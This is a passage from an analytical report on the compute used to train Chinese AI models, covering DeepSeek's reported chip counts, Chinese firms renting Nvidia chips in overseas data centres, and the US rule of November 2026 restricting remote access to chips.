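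Some indirect evidence supports the minutes. Fan and Li's sources said that DeepSeek suspended a second funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports of his comments. That would be an odd reaction if the reports were entirely made up, though it doesn't confirm any particular number. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* also treats the minutes as genuine.

| Statement attributed to Liang | Where it appears | How well attested |
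|---|---|---|
| The biggest gap with the US is in computing resources | Zhang, from the minutes | Unconfirmed, but a newsroom saw the minutes |
| DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months | Zhang, from the minutes | Same, with no outside check on the number |
| All the new funding would not be enough to train a model with 800 billion active parameters | Zhang, from the minutes | Same; the size of the American models is itself a guess |
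| DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips" | ChinaTalk, from the minutes | Unconfirmed and vague |
| Spending 20 billion yuan in 2026 would be an outstanding result for the purchasing team | Circulating Chinese transcript | Unconfirmed |

If the last statement is genuine, it is the most useful one for telling whether DeepSeek is short of chips or money. Liang had just raised 50 billion yuan and wanted to spend it on Nvidia chips within six months, but he doubted that he could find enough, even at a premium. This is stronger evidence than a complaint about a small budget, which a founder has good reason to make to investors, because he has little reason to tell them he may not be able to spend their money.

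The limits on chips and money still overlap. In the transcript, Liang says he would buy chips only at a reasonable price, so when he says he can't find enough, he partly means that he can't find enough at a price worth paying. Export controls make each chip more expensive, and a richer company could outbid the rest. Liang blames both the restrictions on buying chips and China's lower investment in AI. He estimates that training alone would take 50,000 Nvidia GB300s for a model with 800 billion active parameters, which he says DeepSeek couldn't afford. Chip supply seems to have limited what DeepSeek could buy with the money it had, but it would also have needed more money to match the largest American models.

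In the transcript, Liang also says he sets a model's size by the resources available and has seen no sign that larger models stop improving. This suggests DeepSeek would have used extra chips for larger training runs, which supports the export-control explanation. However, the transcript is unconfirmed, and Liang was raising money to buy chips.

The figure of 20,000 chips is hard to check. The analyst Dylan Patel had earlier guessed that DeepSeek, with access to High-Flyer's clusters, had upwards of 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. Both figures could be right if most of the chips Patel counted were H20s, each of which counts as about 0.15 of an H100. Either way, DeepSeek had far less compute than OpenAI, which at the end of 2025 was using about 87 times Liang's figure in H100-equivalents. The minutes also include a claim that DeepSeek matched American results with about a twentieth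 of the compute, which must refer to something narrower than total capacity.

Liang also cites constraints other than chips. Asked about data labelling (paying people to write and mark training examples), he first says that DeepSeek lacks the capital to do it on an American scale. Later in the same session, in The Low Down's translation, he says the bottleneck is time, not money or chips.

### The hardware behind V4

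Much less is known about how DeepSeek trained V4, which it released as a preview in April 2026. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, notes that DeepSeek optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips and that Reuters reported DeepSeek used them for some of the training. But that could mean only the later stages. Cunningham finds no proof that pre-training ran on Huawei hardware, and thinks DeepSeek still reserves Nvidia chips for its most important runs.

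According to the leaked minutes, Huawei allotted DeepSeek about 16,000 chips, which Liang said were equivalent to 4,000 of Nvidia's newer B-series chips. Cunningham considers that ratio reasonable for running models to answer users. For training, he estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten of Huawei's Ascend chips, so the allotment would match only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s.

We can only guess how much compute V4's training used. Liang mentions current models with around 50 billion active parameters. If V4 is that size and was trained on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, an assumption based on other recent models, pre-training took between 6 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The 2,048 H800s that trained V3 could have done that in 100 to 150 days at the same utilisation as for V3. V4's size alone is therefore not evidence that DeepSeek had obtained many more chips, from Huawei or anyone else.

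In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek had built its new model with thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which "seems far-fetched", and DeepSeek didn't respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI*. Nvidia's denial is limited evidence, since a manufacturer may not know where its chips end up after a resale. Liang's supposed remark about "noncompliant chips" is consistent with the report but too vague to confirm it.

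Smuggling on that scale is at least plausible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the public allegations of diverted or missing chips and reaches almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the total. Courts haven't yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. But journalists and investigators surely missed some smuggling. Epoch AI assumes they caught between 10% and 80% of it, which is the main reason its estimate of the true total ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

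The allegations mostly concern intermediaries, so none of this shows what DeepSeek received. But a few thousand chips would be more than DeepSeek used to train V3, and they would hardly be noticeable in a national total of that size. A developer this small could therefore get enough chips for a single training run despite the controls, even while the controls limited China's overall supply.

### What efficiency can and can't make up for

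DeepSeek might have used little compute for training because it needed less. Its engineers were good at saving compute, and Liang says in the transcript that many of his colleagues want the models to be cheap enough for ordinary people. DeepSeek might therefore have chosen a small model even with plenty of chips.

Efficiency, though, explains how DeepSeek kept up better than it explains why DeepSeek used so little compute. A more efficient developer can use the compute it saves to train a better model, and American developers kept scaling up as their algorithms improved. Liang makes a similar point in the transcript, saying that lower costs let DeepSeek train larger models on the chips it has. Efficiency explains DeepSeek's low compute use only if the company preferred the savings to a more capable model.

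Better algorithms cannot close the gap either, unless they help DeepSeek more than its rivals. Epoch AI doubts that they do. A shortage of chips may push a company towards riskier designs that use less compute, but testing new designs takes a lot of compute. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so OpenAI can adopt them. If both companies then need half as much compute for a given result, the one with ten times as much compute keeps its tenfold advantage.

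Copying helps followers because they can skip the failed experiments. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute. But even a developer that knows exactly what to do may need three months for a new training run, while the leader continues to make progress.

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, gives the follower the clearest advantage. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of distilling its Claude models. The savings are easiest to see in DeepSeek's distillation of its own R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough to pass on much of its reasoning ability to a model that has already been pre-trained, whereas V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The distilled Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8%,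 while the version with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

That drop shows one limit of distillation. Distilled models also tend to do worse outside the tests their developers targeted, and a leading company can withhold its best model. Developers probably still need to run their own reasoning training, in which a model learns by trial and error. Partly because of these limits, Epoch AI doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

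RAND argues that export controls affect a country's total compute more than any one training run, because a developer with few chips can still concentrate them on its most important model. The developer then has less compute for experiments and for serving users. Liang also says in the transcript that Chinese researchers run fewer experiments because they have less compute, and he thinks this is why they trail their American counterparts in skill.

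## Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot: training on rented chips abroad

DeepSeek used its own cluster, but until November 2026 China's larger technology companies could also rent Nvidia chips that they couldn't legally import, provided that the chips stayed abroad and belonged to someone else.

### Why renting was legal

The licence rules covered who took delivery of the chips but not who used them. As TechSpot explains, a non-Chinese operator in a permitted country could buy Nvidia's best servers and sell access to them as a cloud service. A customer in Shanghai could then train a model on chips in Malaysia without taking delivery of any.

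Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the US. Selling chips to an American data centre isn't an export, so BIS had few ways to control who used them afterwards. Tan thinks Chinese companies mostly preferred other countries, because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home.

Writers disagree on how much BIS could have done about foreign sites. Tan argues that it could have attached conditions to its export licences but chose not to. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, says it is unclear whether BIS could police cloud deals at all, since its powers concern the movement of physical goods.

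The AI Diffusion Rule would have treated leasing restricted chips to Chinese customers as a violation, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025. The Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over cloud access, passed the House of Representatives 369 to 22 in January 2026. The Senate had not yet passed it in mid-November, according to *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

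### Who owns the chips and runs the sites

Alibaba and ByteDance trained their Qwen and Doubao models at least partly in Singapore and Malaysia, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*. They leased the data centres from non-Chinese operators based there, but the summary doesn't name the operators. The arrangement was lawful only if a third party owned and managed the chips.

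ByteDance has also worked with two named providers. One is Oracle, an American company, which has a cluster for ByteDance in Johor, in southern Malaysia. The other is Aolani, which describes itself as a "Singapore-founded AI Cloud" in a press release carried by Thailand Business News' *Aolani Collaborates With NVIDIA to Expand AI Factory Infrastructure Across Southeast Asia* (2026). That makes it non-American by origin, though it doesn't reveal who owns the company now. Nvidia's response to reports that ByteDance was renting its B200 chips, quoted in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance*, was that it vets all its cloud partners before they receive any products. (The B200, B300 and GB300 belong to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100's.)

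The claim about Moonshot is much weaker. Shortly after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote on X that the company had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports the post as an accusation that Moonshot broke the export rules. But only the alleged acquisition of servers would have been a breach, because using chips in Thailand remotely was legal at the time. Kratsios didn't name the party in Thailand, so nobody outside the government can check who owned the chips or whether the operator was American. According to Stanciuc, Kratsios hadn't coordinated the post with the Commerce Department. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) notes that Nvidia and Moonshot didn't respond to requests for comment.

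In November, Bloomberg reported on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers with B300 chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). At the usual eight chips per server, the 32 servers would hold 256 chips, with roughly a third of the computing power of the cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3. If the documents are genuine, they are evidence of smuggling rather than of renting abroad.

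Several other cases help to show which providers Chinese customers use:

| Customer | Location of the chips | Operator | American? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Singapore and Malaysia | Unnamed local companies | Apparently not |
| ByteDance | Johor, Malaysia | Oracle | Yes |
| ByteDance | South-East Asia | Aolani | No, founded in Singapore |
| Tencent | Mainly Japan and Australia | Datasection | No, Japanese |
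| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up | Indonesia | Unnamed | Unknown |
| Moonshot (alleged) | Thailand | Unnamed | Unknown |
| Shenzhen University | Not stated | Amazon Web Services | Yes |

The newsletter *Weekly* (2026) quotes Michelle Nie of the think tank CNAS on the Shenzhen University case, which Reuters journalists discovered by reading Chinese procurement documents. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* that Google and Microsoft have also rented Nvidia servers outside China to Chinese companies.

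American companies run a minority of the sites in the table but may still supply a large share of the chips, because the Oracle cluster could be very big. The chips are Nvidia's, so the US government has some leverage even over a Japanese or Singaporean provider that wants to buy more.

Chinese companies may also finance operators outside China. Reuters found Singapore filings showing that an Alibaba subsidiary financed Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed. Megaspeed is a Singapore-based provider that serves Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). US authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, and it denies having done so illegally. If Speedmatrix used Alibaba's money to buy chips, Alibaba would be close to owning them, but Reuters doesn't report how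 the money was used.

### How much compute Chinese companies rent

Cloud providers don't publish how much of their capacity goes to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked the four major American ones and got no figures. Researchers therefore have to estimate this share from reported deals or the world's total supply of chips.

ChinaTalk gave each known overseas project a range of possible sizes, which was narrow where reporters had a chip count, as with INF Tech. The Oracle cluster in Johor contributed the most uncertainty. ChinaTalk then added ranges for data centres in the US, Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and other reports, and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals. Its simulation repeatedly drew a value from each range and combined them into a total. The median total was 1.03 million H100-equivalents.

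*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out capacity leaves about 16 million. Subtracting what the leading American AI labs use leaves 11 million, and a closer look at the smaller buyers reduces this to 9 million. The lower bound comes from rentals that journalists and other public sources have reported.

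| Estimate | Size | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | 1.03 million H100-equivalents (range 0.6–1.8 million) | Reported projects, plus an allowance for undiscovered rentals |
| King, lower bound | 0.67 million | Reported rentals only |
| King, upper bound | 9 million | All the chips that anyone could rent |
| Institute for Progress | About a third of China's compute by the end of 2027 | A forecast of the share from overseas data centres |

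King's upper bound is unrealistic because Chinese companies would have to rent every available chip in the world to reach it. King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000 if the press reports are accurate. That is within ChinaTalk's range, but both estimates rely on much the same news coverage, so their agreement is only mild support for either.

ChinaTalk's companion estimate, based on demand, is a more independent check. It puts the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Subtracting the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China leaves 1 million for rented chips. But a modest error in either the total or the count inside China would greatly change the remainder. If demand were 20% lower, the remainder would fall by more than half.

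ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports the forecast, which the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, published in October 2026, before the new restrictions. By ChinaTalk's figures, rented chips already made up 37% of China's compute, so the forecast implies that renting would grow roughly as fast as supply inside China.

All these figures include chips that serve users. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) describes Moonshot's search for Nvidia capacity in Europe in November 2026. The company mainly wanted to run finished models. It also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much rented compute goes into training.

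### Cloud reliance as a result of the chip controls

If ChinaTalk's median is right, renting adds 57% to the compute that Chinese companies have at home. It may add more to the compute they can use for training, since many of the rented chips are Blackwells rather than H20s. But all the rented chips together amount to only about 60% of the compute OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025, so renting falls far short of making up for what Chinese companies lose to the export controls.

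Alibaba runs a large cloud business and knows how to build data centres. ABC News reports that the company spent 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) on capital investment in July to September 2026, about six times the value of Tencent's rental deal in Japan. Companies everywhere rent chips, so renting alone doesn't prove that the export controls are the reason. But it's hard to see why a company with that much money and experience would train its best models in someone else's data centre in Malaysia if it could import the same chips.

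Singapore-based operators told the Financial Times that Chinese demand had grown since April 2025, when the US banned sales of the H20. This timing also fits the explanation that companies rent abroad because they can't buy at home. However, the US dropped the AI Diffusion Rule only weeks later, which made overseas leases look safer, and demand for AI compute was rising everywhere, so the operators' account doesn't show how much each of these contributed to the growth.

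Some companies might keep renting even if they could buy more chips. Wccftech cites a Bernstein Research analyst who thinks Chinese companies may find renting more attractive. But in 2026 they were choosing between renting Blackwells abroad and applying for licences to import the older H200, so a preference for renting doesn't show what they would do if they could buy Blackwells freely.

These companies rely on foreign clouds mostly because of the export controls, and doing so has raised their training compute. ByteDance's dealings with Oracle are the clearest evidence against the claim that dependence on American cloud providers keeps Chinese models small, because Oracle, an American provider, gave ByteDance access to chips it couldn't have imported. Providers could still be limiting supply somewhat by refusing some Chinese customers. ChinaTalk has heard many stories of Chinese companies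 persistently asking smaller cloud providers for capacity, but doesn't know how many providers agreed.

### Cost and the limits on moving data

In an early report, employees of iFlytek, a Chinese voice-recognition company under US sanctions since 2019, told the Financial Times that renting A100s was costly but workable, according to ForkLog's *Media*.

Tencent's deal suggests that renting chips abroad needn't be prohibitively expensive. Tencent pays $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or $80,000 a chip. If the contract lasts only two years, that is about $4.60 an hour per chip, and a longer contract would lower the hourly price. ChinaTalk counts a B200 as 2.5 H100-equivalents, so over two years Tencent would pay about $1.80 an hour per H100-equivalent, slightly less than the $2 that DeepSeek assumed for an H800.

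Long contracts are a bigger obstacle than the hourly price, at least for smaller companies. Much of the capacity in South-East Asia is under contracts of five to seven years, according to Tan. Tencent can sign such a contract, but a start-up that doesn't know whether it will exist in five years may struggle to. Renting has other drawbacks, according to Tom's Hardware's account of Chinese companies' talks about renting Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. The customer doesn't own the chips, may have to share them, and depends on the operator's schedule for installing them.

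Chinese data rules also limit what companies can train abroad. Private data can't leave the country, so any training on Chinese users' data has to happen in China. This affects the later stages of training much more than pre-training, which mostly uses public text. A company can pre-train a model in Malaysia and finish it on chips in China. Splitting training this way may become more of a nuisance as the later stages use more compute, though much of that work, such as training on mathematics problems, doesn't need private data either.

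### Whether remote chips suit large training runs

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies probably can't use the rented chips for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. If so, a million rented H100-equivalents would do little to narrow the gap in training compute. In a comment on the article, a reader objected that distance from China doesn't prevent training and that data rules are more likely to be the problem. Tan also considers cloud compute "more than sufficient" for training frontier models.

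The objection is right about a run that stays within one data centre. During training, the chips constantly exchange data with each other but send little to the engineers in China. The training text has to reach the site only once. At four bytes each, V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would take up roughly 60 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. A delay of a fraction of a second between Beijing and Johor makes no difference to a two-month training run.

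Latency does matter when a single run is spread over several distant sites, because the chips have to wait for each other. According to *Weekly*'s summary of a RAND report, developers until recently had to concentrate the training of the most advanced models at one site, though methods for linking sites have improved quickly since 2023. ChinaTalk's argument works if it means that nobody could combine all the rented chips in one run, but nobody could have done that anyway, because the chips belong to different operators in different countries and serve competing customers.

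The size of each rental matters more. According to Tan, INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips are enough to adapt a frontier model but "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. That is true of the largest American models, since a run the size of Grok 4 would take these chips about eight years. But they are equivalent to about 5,750 H100s, nearly three times the size of the cluster that trained V3. At that cluster's rate per H100-equivalent, they could repeat V3's pre-training in under three weeks.

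Tencent's rental is much larger. At V3's rate, 15,000 B200s could perform about 10^26 operations in three months, four times the estimate for Doubao-pro and a bit less than a third of the one for Grok 3. This assumes that all the chips are in one place and used only for that run, which is unlikely, since Datasection's chips are spread over several sites and Tencent has users to serve and experiments to run. Still, Tencent has rented enough compute for a training run larger than any Chinese run with a published estimate. If it hasn't done such a run, the chips may have arrived too recently, or it may have had more urgent uses for them.

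### Access that depends on the US government

The main weakness of renting is that the US could end it. In August 2026, after Kimi K3's strong results, BIS's enforcement arm began listing the countries where Chinese companies use Nvidia chips remotely, although the companies were breaking no law, according to Stanciuc.

There is little sign that fear of losing access kept Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. In November, when a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive made new restrictions look likely, Chinese companies hurried to reserve more capacity. A major Chinese cloud provider discussed locking in Nvidia chips abroad, and smaller AI developers considered approaching providers in South-East Asia, three people told Reuters. The rush shows how much the companies valued the access, but this evidence covers only a few days, and some companies may have been more cautious about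 long contracts in earlier years.

BIS restricted remote access a few days later, and Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia that same week, as The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports. At Tencent's price per chip, $150 million would have rented about 1,900 B200s. At V3's rate, those chips could have completed a training run of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly K3's total, in about four months.

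## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips

The BIS rule that came into force on 19 November 2026 removes much of the legal basis for renting chips abroad. It also tests the explanations for why Chinese models are trained with less compute. If Chinese developers need rented Nvidia chips for their largest training runs, those runs should grow more slowly once the chips become hard to rent. If developers are limited by money instead, the rule should make little difference. The result won't be visible before the middle of 2027, and it will be hard to interpret.

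### What the rule requires

BIS said in a January 2009 opinion that providing computing power over a network doesn't fall under the export rules, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The new rule works around that position by requiring a licence for the chips that provide a cloud service rather than for the service itself.

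A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the site will provide more than 12 million units of TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of those companies count too. Chinese companies already needed a licence to take delivery of such chips abroad, and the new rule also covers chips that they use but someone else has bought.

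Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's alert, explains several provisions that make the requirement hard to avoid. Operators can't get under the threshold by splitting a large cluster among several buildings, because the rule adds together "linked data centers", which are sites that share resources and balance work as a single system. An operator that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence before switching them to Chinese customers. The rule also covers foreign-made servers, however small their share of American parts.

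Data centres that already supply Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". That threat matters most to operators that want more Nvidia chips. An operator that already has all the chips it needs might keep its Chinese customers without a licence. That would still be risky, because the rule also includes claims about the legal status of earlier rentals, though Morrison Foerster considers those claims contestable.

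The second main requirement is a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. It applies whoever the data centre serves. Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they receive the chips themselves and monthly reports are filed. The exemption applies only to the five-country requirement, so Oracle can still equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but apparently not if ByteDance will use more than the threshold amount of it.

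The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. This exemption could be a weak point because ByteDance and Alibaba both run enormous recommender systems, and the chips that run them can also train language models. An operator would have to know what its customer was computing to tell whether the exemption applied.

### Data centres in the US

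The new licence requirement, which Morrison Foerster describes as "worldwide", doesn't apply when chips are delivered within the US, such as when Nvidia delivers them to a data centre in Virginia. It covers exports from the US, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change the user or the use within a foreign country. The summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also refers to "overseas data centers", and Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports that the rule doesn't restrict foreign access to data centres in the US.

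American cloud providers can therefore keep renting any number of chips to Chinese customers from their US sites. Before November, a Chinese company could also rent from operators in Malaysia, Japan and many other places. Now the main way to use thousands of Blackwell chips without anyone needing a licence is to rent them in the US. The rule may make Chinese developers more dependent on American cloud companies.

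So far they have made limited use of this route. The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative whose report Rogelberg summarises, estimates that about 13% of China's remote access runs through data centres in the US. ByteDance accounts for most of that, and the center expects it to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips there by the end of 2026. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, that is 150,000 H100-equivalents, which would put China's total remote access somewhat above 1.15 million, close to ChinaTalk's estimate. This agreement is weak evidence for either estimate, because the range for ByteDance runs from 10,000 chips to 200,000. Some of the chips may also serve TikTok's American business, in which ByteDance still has a 19.9% stake, rather than train Chinese models.

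Rogelberg also reports a much larger estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which expects Chinese spending on computing in American data centres to reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. At the $80,000 per chip that Tencent pays in its Japanese deal, 60,000 chips would cost $4.8 billion and 200,000 would cost $16 billion. Either Chinese use of American data centres is larger than the Center thinks, or the two organisations are counting different things.

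Congress could close this route with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed and the Senate hasn't. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced it in 2025. He argued that controls on physical exports let China "access our tech through the cloud", ABC News reports. His bill would extend export controls to remote access, so BIS could impose restrictions without a shipment abroad and could presumably regulate rentals inside the US too. A Chinese company that signs a long lease in Virginia today takes the risk that the Senate will pass the bill, in addition to its worries about American intelligence agencies.

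### How much training fits under the threshold

With a TPP of about 15,800 for each H100, the threshold of 12 million works out at 760 chips. In 16-bit arithmetic an H100 has a peak speed of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s. If 760 of them ran for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 40% utilisation, they would perform:

760 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) = 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about 70% of the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. DeepSeek's utilisation was lower than 40%, so chip-hours give a more realistic comparison. Pre-training V3 took 2.664 million chip-hours, which 760 chips would supply in 146 days. A Chinese start-up could therefore train a model of V3's size in that time on a cluster rented abroad, without exceeding the threshold for a licence.

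But the largest Chinese training runs have grown since V3 came out in December 2024. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the threshold would need 19 months to match the estimated training compute of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and more than two and a half years to match that of ByteDance's Doubao-pro, so nobody is likely to train a leading model this way. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could in theory halve those times, but DeepSeek's speedup with V3 was far smaller.

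Newer chips reach the threshold sooner. If a B200 counts as 2.5 H100s, about 300 of them are enough, or 38 servers with eight chips each. The rentals whose size is known, or can be estimated from the price, are all well above that:

| Cluster | Chips | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own cluster for V3, for comparison | 2,048 H800s | 2.7 |
| Moonshot's abandoned deal in Indonesia | About 1,900 B200s, estimated from the price | 6 |
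| INF Tech in Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwells | 8 |
| Tencent's deal with Datasection | 15,000 B200s over several sites | 49 |

A company could stay within the rule by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. It could use these 7,000 chips for experiments and for serving users, which don't require the chips to work together. But if it linked the ten sites to train one model, they would seem to meet the definition of linked data centres, and the total would be nine times the threshold. The rule therefore limits the size of a single training run more tightly than it limits the total compute a company can rent.

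### The first reactions

On 18 November, two days after BIS released the text, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on an earnings call that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training timelines of Tencent's next models. According to the Associated Press, he added that everyone would have less advanced compute regardless of when they had started leasing abroad, which suggests that he didn't expect existing contracts to protect Tencent. On 19 November Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for expanding its data centres.

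These are predictions by executives speaking to investors, and blaming Washington is a convenient way to prepare investors for delays. Still, both companies have plenty of money. Alibaba had just reported a 60% rise in capital investment, so it has little reason to reduce its plans unless it doubts it can get enough chips. Wu's target includes capacity for Alibaba's cloud customers as well as for training, so his remark is weaker evidence about future models than Lau's.

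Lenders and suppliers have already acted. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, reported on 25 November that bankers had paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. Even at $80,000 a chip, the loan would pay for 6,000 Blackwells, about twenty times the threshold. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at the investment bank Maybank, told them that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia.

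A pause is easy to reverse, and some of this caution may have another cause. Nvidia's chief executive resigned a few days before the rule appeared, over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, and returned on 23 November. His resignation gave a bank considering a loan for Nvidia chips in Malaysia reason to hesitate that month even without the BIS rule. If the loan goes ahead once the operator has a licence, the rule will have delayed ByteDance by a few months.

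The Institute for Progress's projection is the best baseline for judging the rule, because it predates the rule. The institute expected the compute available to Chinese companies through overseas data centres to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027. This increase of 1.8 million is slightly more than all the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

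The think tank forecast that overseas data centres would provide about a third of China's compute by the end of 2027, which implies a total of about 8.4 million H100-equivalents. If rented compute stayed at 1 million instead, the total would be 6.6 million, about a fifth lower. If the rule ended all renting abroad, the total would be a third lower than forecast. Both calculations assume that supply inside China grows as projected, which has become less likely since Nvidia stopped shipping the H200.

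Rogelberg reports that SemiAnalysis, writing after the rule took effect, still expects large Chinese cloud companies to double their leasing of overseas data centres between 2026 and 2029. The two forecasts use different measures, so they can't be compared exactly, but doubling in three years is far slower than nearly tripling in one. If SemiAnalysis is right, the rule will have slowed the growth of renting without reversing it.

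### What training compute in 2027 could show

Models released in the first months of 2027 will provide little evidence of the rule's effect, since developers will have trained many of them before the February deadline on chips they had already rented. Models released from about the middle of the year will be more useful for judging it.

The rule is also unlikely to make training compute fall outright. The largest Chinese runs had been growing 2.9 times a year in Epoch AI's preferred fit, so if they merely stayed the same size for a year, they would end up about two-thirds below the trend. The rule's effect could easily be smaller than that. Sigrid Wang, an analyst at Hutong Research in China, estimates that overseas data centres provide roughly 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese companies, according to Kok and colleagues. ChinaTalk's estimate is 37%. If Chinese companies lost all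 of this overseas compute and their largest runs shrank in proportion, they would fall four or five months behind the trend. A shortfall of this size could be too small to detect in any single model, given the margin of error in estimates of training compute.

Comparing companies would be more informative. Alibaba and ByteDance trained leading models at least partly abroad, while DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster. If growth in training compute slowed sharply at Alibaba and ByteDance during 2027 but not at DeepSeek, that would be good evidence that access to rented chips had been supporting their largest runs. It would also count against the money explanation, because both companies could still afford the chips. The end of H200 shipments makes the result somewhat harder to interpret, since it reduces supply inside China at the same time. A slowdown at all three companies could come from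 either change, though both changes restrict access to chips rather than money.

If training compute keeps growing as before, the conclusion is less clear. It might mean that chips were never the main limit. But BIS might also have granted many licences, or Chinese companies might have moved to American data centres, smuggled more chips or made more of their own. They could also have given their largest runs priority and cut back on experiments and serving users. The rule would then hurt them without affecting the training compute that outsiders can estimate.

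Alibaba could also complete a record-breaking training run in late 2027 while smaller Chinese companies such as Moonshot face a severe shortage of compute. Ho expects companies to compete fiercely for the compute inside China, and thinks Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba are best placed to secure it because they invested early in domestic data centres. Start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from these rivals.

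The rule is an export control that takes effect through cloud providers, so even a clear slowdown in training compute among companies that rent chips abroad wouldn't show whether export controls or reliance on American cloud was the cause. If a provider in Malaysia refused ByteDance for lack of a licence, for example, the refusal would fit both the claim that US rules keep chips out of reach and the claim that developers who rent are vulnerable to being cut off.

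Rentals inside the US could separate the two explanations, because the law still lets providers decide whether to rent chips there to Chinese developers. If Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle rent these developers as much as they ask for, and the developers keep up their training compute, American cloud providers will have made up for some of the compute that export controls took away. If the providers refuse or offer only small amounts, while American customers of the same size get what they want, that would be direct evidence that the providers limit supply. They might also refuse because they fear the next rule, so their stated reasons would matter. Unless the providers publish figures on their Chinese customers, outsiders will again have to rely on leaks and procurement documents.

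## Huawei's chips and the H200 licences: supply inside China

As renting chips abroad gets harder, Chinese developers depend more on chips at home, mostly Huawei's Ascends and whichever Nvidia chips both governments allow in. These can't bring China's total computing power close to America's this decade. But a single training run needs far less computing power than a whole country has, and China may already have enough of its own chips for a larger run than any it is known to have completed.

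### What limits Huawei's output

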